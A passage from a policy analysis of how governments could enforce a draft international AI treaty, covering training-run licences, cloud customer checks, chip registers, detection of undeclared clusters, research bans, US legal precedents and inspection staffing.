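Once the run begins, the technical body can ask for checkpoints (saved copies of the partly trained model) and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. Article IV contains no procedure for revoking an approval, so national law would have to supply one. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act normally requires an agency to give a licence-holder written notice and a chance to comply before revoking a licence, with exceptions for wilful violations and public safety.

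An AI agency would need to rely on those exceptions because training can be very quick. An H100 chip performs about 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and Scher and colleagues assume that a training run achieves half of that. At this speed, 1,000 chips would finish the company's run in about 28 hours. The revocation order would also have to cover saved checkpoints, because a company that loses its licence nine-tenths of the way through a run still has a nearly complete model.

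Some ways to get a better model don't require a licensed training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists four that other researchers have identified: retraining an existing model a little, copying abilities from a large model into a smaller one, enlarging a model after its main training, and using more computation each time the model answers a question. The MIRI draft addresses the first by separately capping further training of models that predate the agreement at 10^23 FLOP. A training licence cannot cover the fourth, because it does not involve training.

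### What cloud providers can see

Many developers rent chips by the hour from cloud providers instead of owning them. The provider knows which chips a customer used, for how long and with what network connections, because it needs most of this information for billing. Ansari thinks regulators could already use these records, though they don't cover clusters that a company owns and runs itself.

Providers know much less about what the customer is doing. They generally do not look inside customers' programs, and many customers would leave if they did. Software can estimate from the outside whether a job is AI training, because training has a recognisable pattern of power use and network traffic. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Suppose a provider ran 10,000 jobs, of which 100 were training runs. If such a classifier had the same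 5% error rate on training runs and other jobs, it would miss five training runs and wrongly flag 495 other jobs. Nobody has systematically tested these tools on customers who disguise their work.

A customer can also divide a job among providers. On MIRI's assumptions, a run of 10^22 FLOP, the point at which the draft requires approval, takes about 2,800 chip-hours. At an illustrative price of $3 per chip-hour, this costs $8,400. If the customer uses ten providers, each sells it 280 chip-hours, or 35 hours on a single eight-chip server. The customer does not have to link the servers, because it can train at one provider, save a checkpoint and continue at the next. A forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP is a hundred times larger and correspondingly harder to disguise as small orders.

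Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim to have each provider add up a customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of the threshold. If the warning came at half the threshold, a customer who divided the run equally among three providers would never trigger it. To catch this customer, an agency would have to pool the records of all providers, including foreign ones, and give each customer a single identifier.

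The name on the account may belong to a reseller or a shell company, a problem banks have long faced too. Since 2018, American banks have had to identify everyone who owns at least 25% of a company that opens an account, and one person who controls it, according to Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026). Five partners who each own 20% would all fall below the ownership threshold. In November 2026 the Treasury proposed relaxing the rule, partly by letting banks take ownership details from third parties. Cloud suppliers may soon have to check further than banks do, because a US rule from the same month on remote access to chips could require them to learn about their customers' customers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

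### The American proposal of January 2024

The United States has already tried to make cloud providers check who their foreign customers are. In *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, proposed a rule for American companies that rent out computing infrastructure. Each provider would have had to keep a written programme for identifying these customers, including the beneficial owners of each account, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024). Foreign resellers of American services would have had to verify their customers too.

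Providers would also have had to tell the government when a foreign person used their services to train a large AI model that could help in cyberattacks, according to Baker Botts (2024). The bureau could have inspected a provider's identification programme while investigating foreign misuse. It could also have banned or restricted dealings with particular foreign persons or whole jurisdictions. *Know Your Cloud Customer* (Egan, Simon and colleagues, 2024) describes this power as a response to cyber abuse of American cloud services.

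Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on "Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities" and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) traced the Commerce Department's proposed rule to two executive orders, a 2021 order on cyberattacks and a 2023 order on AI. Comments closed in April 2024. Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025, which weakened the basis for reporting training runs but left the 2021 order in place. As of March 2025, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, listed the rule as proposed and not enacted. No final rule or formal withdrawal appears to have followed.

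The 2023 order told the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring cloud providers to check their customers' identities, but the rule never took effect. Ansari overstates this by writing that the order imposed the checks and so set a working precedent. The rule would not have applied to American customers anyway, because it was meant to stop foreign hackers. A treaty that obliges a government to police its own developers would have to start with domestic customers.

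### How the register grows as the threshold falls

MIRI set the largest unmonitored cluster at 16 H100s because of how long a training run would take on a cluster that size. Running at half their full speed on 8-bit numbers, the 16 chips perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in two years. The earlier estimate of 18 days and five years assumed 16-bit numbers and 40% of full speed. A cluster of 1,000 H100s reaches 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, so a government that left clusters of that size off its register could miss a forbidden run.

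*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world has about 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If each chip counts as one H100, dividing this stock by the size of the smallest registered cluster gives the largest possible number of sites. The paper also cites 2023 counts of actual data centres, which include many with no AI chips.

| Smallest cluster on the register | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Most sites the chip stock could fill | Data centres of at least this power |
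|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | 202 | – |
| 10,000 H100s | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 2,020 | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 H100s | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 20,200 | 1,325 to 30,000 |
| 100 H100s | 28 hours | 117 days | 202,000 | 10,000 to 30,000 |
| 16 H100s | 7.3 days | 2 years | 1.26 million | – |

The real number of AI sites must be far below the maximum, because most chips sit in relatively few large facilities. An agency could license most of the world's AI computing power by registering perhaps a thousand sites, but licensing the small remainder would take nearly all of its time. Lowering the size threshold from 10,000 chips to 100 multiplies the number of data centres by between 8 and 90. If the number kept growing at the same rate down to 16 chips, the register would have to cover roughly 20,000 to 180,000 sites worldwide. This extrapolation is crude, and it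 leaves out servers outside data centres, such as those in offices and university basements.

### Finding clusters that nobody declared

In an appendix to their draft, Scher and colleagues rate eleven ways for a government to find chip clusters on its own territory. The ratings are their judgement and do not come from trials. Four of the methods show how the task changes with the size of the cluster.

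| Method | 10,000 H100s or more | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reporting | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Sales records | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful |
| Electricity use | Somewhat useful | – | – | – |
| Whistleblowers | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful |

Compulsory reporting deserves its high rating where owners are honest. Dishonest owners will not report, but the duty still makes them easier to prosecute, because once failing to declare a cluster is an offence, prosecutors no longer have to prove what the chips were doing.

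Sales records are the best check on the reports. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. A government should be able to trace more chips than Epoch AI did, because it can compel Nvidia's distributors to hand over their records. Sales records are probably least reliable for small clusters, which an owner can assemble by buying a few chips at a time from second-hand dealers.

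Electricity records are of limited help in finding AI chips. A cluster of 100 H100s draws about 100 kilowatts, and millions of American businesses use power on that scale. Even a site with 10,000 chips, drawing 10 megawatts, can resemble a factory or a cryptocurrency mine. Satellite images are somewhat more useful because they show cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a 10,000-chip facility usually needs cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. A 1,000-chip facility has the same cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive outside.

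Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could find most facilities down to about 10,000 H100s and that detection gets much harder below this. They acknowledge that the figure depends on a single study and that deliberate concealment could hide larger sites. A government searching its own territory could probably find smaller facilities, since its police can get warrants and question electricians. But only one or two people may know about a 16-chip cluster, which leaves few potential whistleblowers.

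For clusters of 100 chips or fewer, Scher and colleagues have more confidence in undercover purchases and monitoring of the black market, which they rate very useful. They give the same rating to paying owners to come forward. The government could buy the chips outright or offer cheap electricity to owners who move them into a monitored building. These offers might find more clusters than detectives would, because most owners of small clusters have no reason to break the law and would mainly resent the trouble of complying.

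The same appendix allows until the second year to register clusters of 16 to 100 chips, but Article V sets a deadline of 120 days. A government that followed the appendix would breach the treaty for more than a year. A real treaty should adopt staged deadlines, an option Scher and colleagues discuss, so that parties can tell a slow search from a refusal to search.

### What tracking built into the chips would add

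Software on the chips could help officials check where the chips are. In the method that Ansari considers closest to use, a chip answers a coded challenge from a server at a known location. The delay sets an upper limit on the distance between them, because no signal travels faster than light. A reply that takes four milliseconds puts the chip within 600 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

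This method could show that a chip registered in Ohio has not been moved to Asia, but it could not distinguish a licensed data centre from an unlicensed one across town. If a chip stopped responding, the agency would not know whether it had been broken, unplugged or stolen. Chips already in use would need new firmware, the basic software that runs the hardware, and Scher and colleagues admit that owners could decline to install it. They suggest bundling it with security updates that owners want. They expect the method to work better against private owners than against governments.

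Meters that count a chip's operations would be more useful, since they could show how large a training run was. The H100 already has such counters, but Nvidia built them to find faults, and someone with access to the firmware could interfere with them. Tamper-resistant meters exist only as designs. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread. A treaty signed in 2027 could therefore not depend on them before about 2032, and perhaps not until 2035. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful about retrofits, which they think could take one or two years if the authorities have already tracked the chips. An ordinary register is therefore a sensible first investment even for governments that hope to automate the work later.

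### Cost, concentration and privacy

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Most of the licensing cost comes from small sites, so it depends heavily on how low the treaty sets its limits. Koopmanschap and Barten list two rival plans that would license hardware only above higher limits, one of about 100 H100s (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and the other of 1,000 H100s (Anthony Aguirre). Both plans can exempt smaller sites because they prohibit training only above 10^27 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s would need 32 years to reach. The saving may not last, because these limits would also have to fall as algorithms improve, and small sites would then have to register.

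Licensing also tends to favour large companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers and paperwork over more business. MIRI's draft would add to their advantage by moving small clusters into large monitored data centres. Scher and colleagues reply that owners would keep their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Remote access would be convenient, but a start-up might still have to depend on a data centre run by a company that sells a competing model. Legislators could reduce this danger by making operators accept any licensed tenant at published prices, as many countries do with pipelines and telephone networks.

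Privacy was among the main objections to the 2024 cloud rule. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, told the Commerce Department it had "grave concerns" about harm to companies, to users who value the security of sensitive information, and ultimately to national security. Egan and Heim's proposal addresses part of the privacy objection, since a provider can count chip-hours without reading a customer's data or code. MIRI's licence for training runs is far more intrusive because officials would see all the code and data, which may include medical records and trade secrets. The inspectors would include employees of a rival government. The draft requires supervised and logged access and forbids inspectors to take storage devices away, but it can't prevent them from remembering what they read.

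An agency that only had to enforce a limit on the size of training runs could do without most of this material, because multiplying chip-hours by the chips' top speed gives an upper bound on a run's size. An agency needs the code mainly to check that the developer used approved methods. A treaty without a list of approved methods could therefore protect trade secrets much better, but it would miss improvements in algorithms.

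## Policing universities, researchers and small groups

A government that licensed every large data centre would still have to police research, because MIRI's draft treaty also requires parties to prevent work that would make large data centres unnecessary. Such work can take very few people and very little computing power. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer in a 2017 paper, *Attention Is All You Need*. They trained their largest model in three and a half days on one machine with eight chips, using about 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP. The draft treaty requires approval only for training runs more than 400 times that size.

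Hardware has become much faster since then. A single H100 can perform 10^20 FLOP in about three days, which would cost about $200 at a rental price of $3 an hour. A graduate student could pay that from a personal account without any licensing office noticing. The result may be an idea short enough to email, and officials cannot take it back once a few people have understood it.

Limits on training slow research somewhat. Some improvements show their value only in large models, so companies usually test promising ideas at several model sizes before relying on them. A small group that could not run the larger tests would find it harder to tell a real advance from a lucky result.

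### What the ban would cover

Article VIII of the draft restricts four kinds of research: better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train models outside monitored sites, advances in making AI chips, and designs for faster or more efficient chips. The treaty's technical body would class each activity as Controlled or Banned. Governments would monitor Controlled activities and prevent Banned ones. The article also prohibits funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing research on banned topics, so a university lecture on a banned topic could break the treaty.

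Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal, but universities would struggle to separate it from restricted research. A method that halves the computation needed to train a cancer-detection model may work just as well on a general model, and the team may not know this when it starts. Article IX would have each government set up a secure channel for researchers to report restricted discoveries they make by accident. It also suggests that officials track where former AI researchers work and that the United States and China place auditors inside high-risk organisations.

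### How many people a regulator would watch

Scher and colleagues estimate the sizes of several groups that a government might need to track. The evidence for these estimates varies widely.

| Group | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | Common belief, and a remark by the head of an Amazon research lab that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget |
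| Technical staff at leading AI companies | About 5,000 | 2,708 names on documents from six developers, plus an allowance for other companies |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 | No source given |
| Employees of AI hardware companies | About 1 million | Total staff of ten companies, 896,000 |
| People with basic AI skills | Millions or tens of millions | 8 million users of the model-sharing site Hugging Face; 4.8 million students of one online course |

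The figure of 5,000 is a reasonable guess at the group's size, though nearly half of it is an allowance for companies that publish no comparable lists. Anyone who moved between two of the six developers may appear twice. The conference figure may also count people twice, and it presumably includes students and recruiters. The hardware total includes everyone at Samsung, even those who work on phones and refrigerators. Scher and colleagues accept that only a few thousand of the million people may be crucial.

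A regulator who wanted to stop the leading companies from continuing their work could concentrate on their 5,000 staff. Finding an unknown student with a good idea would mean searching among millions of people. If one official could interview 200 people a year, interviewing everyone annually would take 25 officials for the company staff, 350 for the conference attendees and 25,000 for five million people with basic skills.

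These headcounts are also based on people doing the research. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable of advancing superintelligence by themselves, and warned that checking what a finished model is working on would be much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one. Models have since become considerably better at technical work, so a small group may now need fewer people than estimated.

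### Secrecy laws

The broadest American precedent for a research ban is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act and its 1954 successor restrict information about making nuclear weapons from the moment anyone produces it, even a private person who has never seen a government document. Lawyers call such information "born secret". A similar statute for AI could make a training method secret as soon as someone thought of it.

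The main court test of the born-secret rule came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews, and a small political magazine planned to print his article. In *United States v. The Progressive*, a federal judge in Wisconsin barred publication, partly because wrongly allowing it might contribute to nuclear war. The order held for about six months, until a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case and the magazine published the article. No higher court ever decided whether the rule violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

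The case suggests that an American judge may stop a publication if a statute authorises it and the danger is great enough. But the order applied to only one magazine, and the information was published elsewhere. Readers of Morland's article would also have needed plutonium or enriched uranium to build a bomb, whereas a reader of a paper on AI training might need only a few rented chips to use its methods.

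Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent commissioner must withhold a patent application from publication if the head of an interested agency considers disclosure harmful to national security, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The inventor may then be unable to publish or even use the invention. The Federation of American Scientists (2013, 2018) counted 5,445 secrecy orders in force, then 5,792 five years later. *Your patent sucks*, a video on patent law, gives 6,543 for fiscal 2025.

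Very few new orders affect private inventors without government support. There were 18 in fiscal 2025, according to the video, and 21 in 2013. The Federation of American Scientists thought these orders might be open to a free-speech challenge but knew of none. The law would do little to restrict AI research in any case, because it applies only to people who seek a patent, not to researchers who post their methods online.

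### Export rules and code as speech

The export rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States also apply in university laboratories. Officials call such a release a deemed export, and it may require a licence.

The fundamental-research exclusion exempts most university work from the rule. It covers research in science, engineering and mathematics that the researchers intend to publish and for which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions. The exclusion does the opposite of what an AI research ban would need, because a professor may need a licence to share a controlled training method privately with a foreign student but not to publish it to the whole world.

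Attempts to control publication through export licences have faced First Amendment challenges. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code. The State Department classed the program as a munition and told him he needed a licence. He sued, and in 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code is speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three appeal judges held that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion and applicants no prompt way to challenge a refusal in court. The full appeals court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the decision, which is therefore not binding precedent. The government relaxed its encryption rules before the court could rule again.

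Later rulings leave more room for regulation. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress ban teaching even peaceful skills to designated terrorist groups. A ban on teaching AI methods to anyone would go much further.

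In the United States, a ban on research experiments, which are conduct, would therefore be easier to defend in court than a ban on papers and lectures. The government could also refuse to fund banned topics, which Scher and colleagues suggest as a starting point. Refusing funds would affect universities quickly because they depend on federal grants, but private companies do much of the leading research and do not need the money.

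### Dangerous pathogens in university laboratories

The United States already regulates some university research in detail. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department jointly manage the Federal Select Agent Program, which since 2003 has regulated work with dangerous pathogens and toxins such as anthrax, Ebola virus and ricin.

A laboratory applies by listing its premises, the agents it wants, the people who will handle them and the work they will do. Officials inspect the site before issuing a certificate, which normally lasts three years. The FBI checks each person against official records for disqualifying facts such as serious convictions, drug use or unlawful presence in the country. Later inspections can be unannounced. A few experiments need separate approval, such as giving a pathogen drug resistance that could make the disease harder to control.

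The Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered organisations at the end of 2024, 36% of them academic, and 8,902 people with clearance, according to its annual report. Officials carried out 196 inspections that year and refused access to 18 people. The programme's *Analysis of FSAP Inspection Report Departures* lists 3,447 violations from 2019 to 2023, of which 1,511 concerned biosafety. The average number of violations per inspection fell from 4.2 to 3.1.

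Officials seldom punish these violations. In 2024 they did not suspend or revoke any registrations, and they referred one organisation for a possible fine. They told the FBI about 14 security matters, most of them losses due to poor record-keeping. The law allows heavier penalties, including up to five years in prison for knowingly possessing a listed agent without registration. Texas A&M University paid $1 million in 2008 after failing to report infections and exposures among its laboratory workers. A campaign group had uncovered the first of these cases through a public-records request.

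The Federal Select Agent Program clears more people than Scher and colleagues think do technical work at the leading AI companies worldwide, which is encouraging for an AI regulator. Its record on speed is mixed. One of the seven new registrations it approved in 2024 had been pending since 2019, though the programme describes its feedback to laboratories after inspections in 2025 as timely (Federal Select Agent Program, 2026).

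The programme also has trouble with laboratories outside the register. An early audit by the Agriculture Department's inspector general (USDA OIG) found that the department had not done enough to ensure that everyone holding listed agents had registered. CDC's proposed rule *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024) describes at least 100 cases since 2003 in which people discovered listed agents that they were not registered to hold. Many of the samples belonged to staff who had left, and some had sat unused since decades before the rules began. These holders mostly seem to have been careless, and they reported themselves. The programme's figures cannot show how many people hide samples deliberately.

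A ban on AI research would be harder to enforce on the biosafety model because algorithms, unlike pathogens, are not physical materials. Biosafety officials can start from a list of organisms and ask who has them, but an AI agency would have to define the forbidden ideas and then find out who is working on them. Tips from the public might help, but the confidential reporting lines for pathogen work have received no more than five reports in any year since 2015.

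### He Jiankui and the gene-edited babies

A records check would probably not have stopped He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist who implanted human embryos after editing their genes to try to make the children resistant to HIV. Twin girls were born in 2018 and a third child the next year. He worked at a university in Shenzhen but was on unpaid leave when the twins were born.

Chinese rules already forbade this, but they carried no specific criminal penalty. Health ministry standards from 2003 barred clinics from altering the genes of embryos for reproduction, and research guidelines from the same year barred scientists from implanting embryos used in research. Provincial investigators later found that He Jiankui had organised the project from 2016, evaded supervision and used a forged ethics approval. His team also had other men take blood tests in place of the HIV-positive fathers, who would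 not have qualified for fertility treatment.

Several foreign scientists knew at least part of He Jiankui's plan. Some advised him against it, and an American Nobel laureate learned of the pregnancy about seven months before the public did. As far as public accounts show, none of them alerted the Chinese authorities. The trial became public in November 2018, when a reporter for *MIT Technology Review* found it in a public registry where He's team had recently entered it. The Associated Press reported the births soon afterwards, and He then defended the work at a conference in Hong Kong.

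He Jiankui's university dismissed him. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally, and convicted two colleagues. He left prison in 2022 and returned to research. After the convictions, China made implanting gene-edited embryos a specific crime.

He Jiankui's gene-editing project needed couples, embryologists and a fertility clinic, so it left far more traces than developing a new training algorithm would. Even so, the authorities acted only after he sought recognition for it. An AI researcher who wanted recognition might also reveal his work, but one who wanted a commercial or military advantage would have good reason to keep it secret.

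### Whether a ban could afford to miss a few

Scher and colleagues argue that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so a ban backed by professional disapproval would have a large effect. They cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to voluntary limits on experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The reaction to He Jiankui's creation of gene-edited babies also supports their argument. More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned his work within about a day, and nobody is publicly known to have repeated it.

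AI researchers are much less united. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms humans at every task. Most respondents put the risk lower. Many people in the field also earn high salaries for work the treaty would ban. Professional disapproval might develop after a ban, as it has in other fields, but a government could not count on it from the start.

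If 99.9% of the 70,000 conference attendees obeyed the ban, 70 would break it. They would have to find each other, raise money and work without open conferences or new published results to build on. They would be very unlikely to match the present rate of progress, which depends on thousands of people reading each other's work. The ban could therefore slow the field a great deal even if it never stopped them.

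It would offer less protection against a single large discovery, since 70 people is far more than the eight who wrote the transformer paper. Suppose a hidden group found an improvement as large as the transformer, which cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. On MIRI's assumptions, 16 H100s could then match a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about 100 days instead of two years. The group would own too few chips to appear on the treaty's register.

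Governments could pay people to do other work so that fewer are tempted to join such a group. From 1994 the International Science and Technology Center funded peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists, and Scher and colleagues treat it as a model for supporting AI researchers who lose their jobs. Supporting 5,000 people at an illustrative $1 million each would cost $5 billion a year. The payments would not reach a student whom no government knows about.

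## Inspection powers and inspectors

A register of chips contains only what their owners have told the government. To check it, officials have to look at the machines, read the logs and question the staff. They need enough inspectors to do this and the legal powers to do it when a company objects, but few governments have both for AI.

### One inspection, from trigger to follow-up

The European Union has the most detailed published procedure for inspecting an AI developer, though it covers models on the market and not the size of training runs. The Commission's AI Office has sole authority over general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The office's power to evaluate them took effect on 2 August 2026.

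If the office suspected that a developer's protections against misuse in cyberattacks were weaker than the company claimed, it would normally begin by asking for documents. *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act lets the office evaluate the model itself if the documents are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its scientific panel. It must first consult a board of member states. Its request for access must state the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing.

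The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows officials to demand a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), its source code and access to the computers that host it. This access can match or exceed what the company gives its own employees. Officials can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what they looked at, so that its engineers can't see which weaknesses are being tested and fix only those. According to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), the Commission can interview employees during an investigation and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

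Outside experts may do the testing. The Commission has to consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with one in the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible, but it shrinks the already small pool of people who know how to test these models.

If the evidence points to a violation, the Commission sends the company its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply before it can impose a fine. In an emergency, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before opening formal proceedings. An agency enforcing a limit on training would need this power routinely, since some runs last little more than a day.

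Article 92 does not expressly let officials enter a building, which inspectors under an AI treaty would have to do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes visits in which inspectors count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave. Governments could start such visits immediately if they had access, but most of the report's technical methods need years of development. Inspectors could also compare serial numbers with the register, copy records of power use and computing jobs, and interview technicians separately about what the machines had been doing.

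Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider staff interviews and whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up but are unsure how well they would work. That depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

### When a company refuses entry

In September 1975 a workplace-safety inspector arrived at an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. Nobody had complained about the firm; it had come up in the agency's selection process. Bill Barlow, who ran the business, asked to see a warrant and, when the inspector had none, refused to let him into the employees' work area. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the US Supreme Court sided with Barlow by five votes to three, holding that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, protects business premises as well as homes.

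The ruling leaves inspectors considerable power. A judge can issue a warrant without evidence that a particular company has broken the law, provided the agency chose the site under a general plan based on neutral criteria. A random draw from a chip register should qualify. The judge can also issue the warrant without telling the company, which preserves surprise. The main danger is delay. Barlow's dispute lasted 32 months because the government insisted that it needed no warrant. An AI agency should get warrants in advance for sites where it expects a refusal.

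American law allows inspections without a warrant in "closely regulated" industries. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the US Supreme Court majority counted only four such industries in 45 years: liquor, firearms, mining and automobile junkyards. Even in these industries, the inspections must serve a substantial government interest and be necessary to the regulations, and the statute must make them certain and regular enough to replace a warrant. The Court accepted warrantless mine inspections in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981) partly because the law set out a regular inspection scheme.

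Data centres as a group would probably not count as a closely regulated industry, since they have no long history of close supervision and most of their work is harmless. *Patel* concerned a Los Angeles rule that let police read hotel guest registers on demand, and the majority refused to treat hotels as closely regulated because they are not inherently dangerous. Cloud providers resemble hotels in that they rent space to customers and keep records of who those customers are. Sites licensed for large training runs would be more likely to qualify, especially if Congress found such runs hazardous and set a schedule of inspections.

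An agency could use an administrative subpoena, which an official can usually issue without a judge, to see a cloud provider's customer records. The provider must have a chance to take any objection to a neutral decision-maker, such as an administrative law judge, before it faces a penalty. Under *Patel*, an officer who suspects tampering can guard the records in the meantime. The equivalent for an AI agency would be an order to preserve the logs, but the training run could easily finish before the objection is resolved unless the agency could also pause the run.

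Inspections prompted by a foreign government would face a higher barrier. The draft by Scher and colleagues, for example, allows another party to request a challenge inspection at short notice. When the US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it required officials to obtain a criminal warrant, based on probable cause, for any challenge inspection that an owner resisted. If the Senate attached the same condition to an AI treaty, an American judge might not issue a warrant based on a tip from Chinese intelligence with no disclosed source.

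### The national accounts behind nuclear inspections

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) depend on governments' own accounts of their nuclear material. The IAEA's standard agreement with states that have no nuclear weapons requires each state to run a national accounting system for this material. Plant operators measure their uranium and plutonium and record every delivery and shipment. A national authority collects the figures and reports them to the IAEA. IAEA inspectors then compare the reports with the plants' records, count items and take samples.

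The central calculation is a simple balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant begins the year with 500 kg of material, receives 200 kg, ships 180 kg and ends with 517 kg. It should have 520 kg, so 3 kg is missing. Small differences are normal because no measurement is exact, and inspectors must judge whether measurement error could explain this one. If the material were plutonium, the difference would be a serious concern, because the IAEA treats 8 kg as enough for a bomb.

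Scher and Thiergart describe a similar method for chips, called compute accounting, in which a data centre's operator shows that it has too few unexplained chip-hours for a forbidden run. A site with 1,000 H100s has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. On MIRI's assumptions, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours, or 39% of that total, and even rough accounts would reveal a gap that large. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes only 2,800, so ruling it out would require accounts accurate to about 0.4%, or about 0.04% at a site with 10,000 chips. Faults, idle time and abandoned jobs could easily create larger gaps.

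Accounting also fails if the owner never declares the material. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material at the Tuwaitha research centre, while Iraq carried out part of a secret weapons programme elsewhere on the same site. The IAEA afterwards sought wider access and more information from governments, but even with wider access it cannot do their nuclear accounting for them. A treaty body for AI would have the same problem with a government that had never compiled a proper chip register.

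### Inspectors who work at the site

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally stations at least two resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. They read the logs, watch tests and walk around the plant whenever they choose. Federal rules require the owner to give them an office and the same immediate access as regular employees. The rules also forbid staff to warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. The NRC normally moves resident inspectors after seven years at most so that they don't get too close to the people they inspect. The industry pays most of the cost through fees.

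Resident inspectors can still miss serious problems. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining held back the high-pressure water. The damage had developed over years while the NRC had inspectors at the plant. The owner later accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly given the NRC false information about the lid's condition. The NRC had relied on the company's account when it let the plant run several weeks past the date by which it had wanted an inspection.

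Resident inspectors would suit the leading AI developers better than the data centres, because far fewer would be needed. Placing two at each of ten developers would require 20 inspectors, compared with 4,000 for the same number at each of 2,000 data centres. Inspectors based at a developer could attend safety meetings and learn what normal work looks like.

### How many inspectors, and how many violations they would find

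For the data centres, visiting inspectors are more realistic. The number an agency needs is

sites × visits per site × person-days per visit ÷ field days per inspector

The figures in this example are illustrative. An agency that visits 2,000 sites twice a year, at 10 person-days a visit, needs 40,000 person-days of fieldwork a year. If each inspector spends 200 days a year in the field, the agency needs 200 inspectors. This is optimistic, because 200 field days leave little time for training, travel and writing reports. At 100 field days each, the agency would need 400 inspectors, plus lawyers and managers.

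An agency with fewer staff could visit 10% of the sites at random once a year, which would take 10 inspectors. If a visit catches an existing violation 80% of the time, the chance of finding any one violator in a given year is 0.10 × 0.80, or 8%. With five independent violators, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.92^5, or about 34%. A single violator who kept going would have an even chance of remaining undetected for about eight years.

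Tips and suspicious records improve these odds. If they raised a violator's chance of a visit from 10% to 50%, the agency would have a 40% chance of catching any one violator and a 92% chance of catching at least one of five. Following these leads is a better use of the first few inspectors than random visits alone, but some random visits are still worth making to catch violators who leave no trace in the records.

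These calculations assume that inspectors can find a violation after it has ended. If they visit twice a year at random times, there is only about a 7% chance that a visit falls within the 12 days that 1,000 H100s need for a run of 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors would therefore depend on the company's own logs for the whole period since their last visit.

### The staff that regulators have

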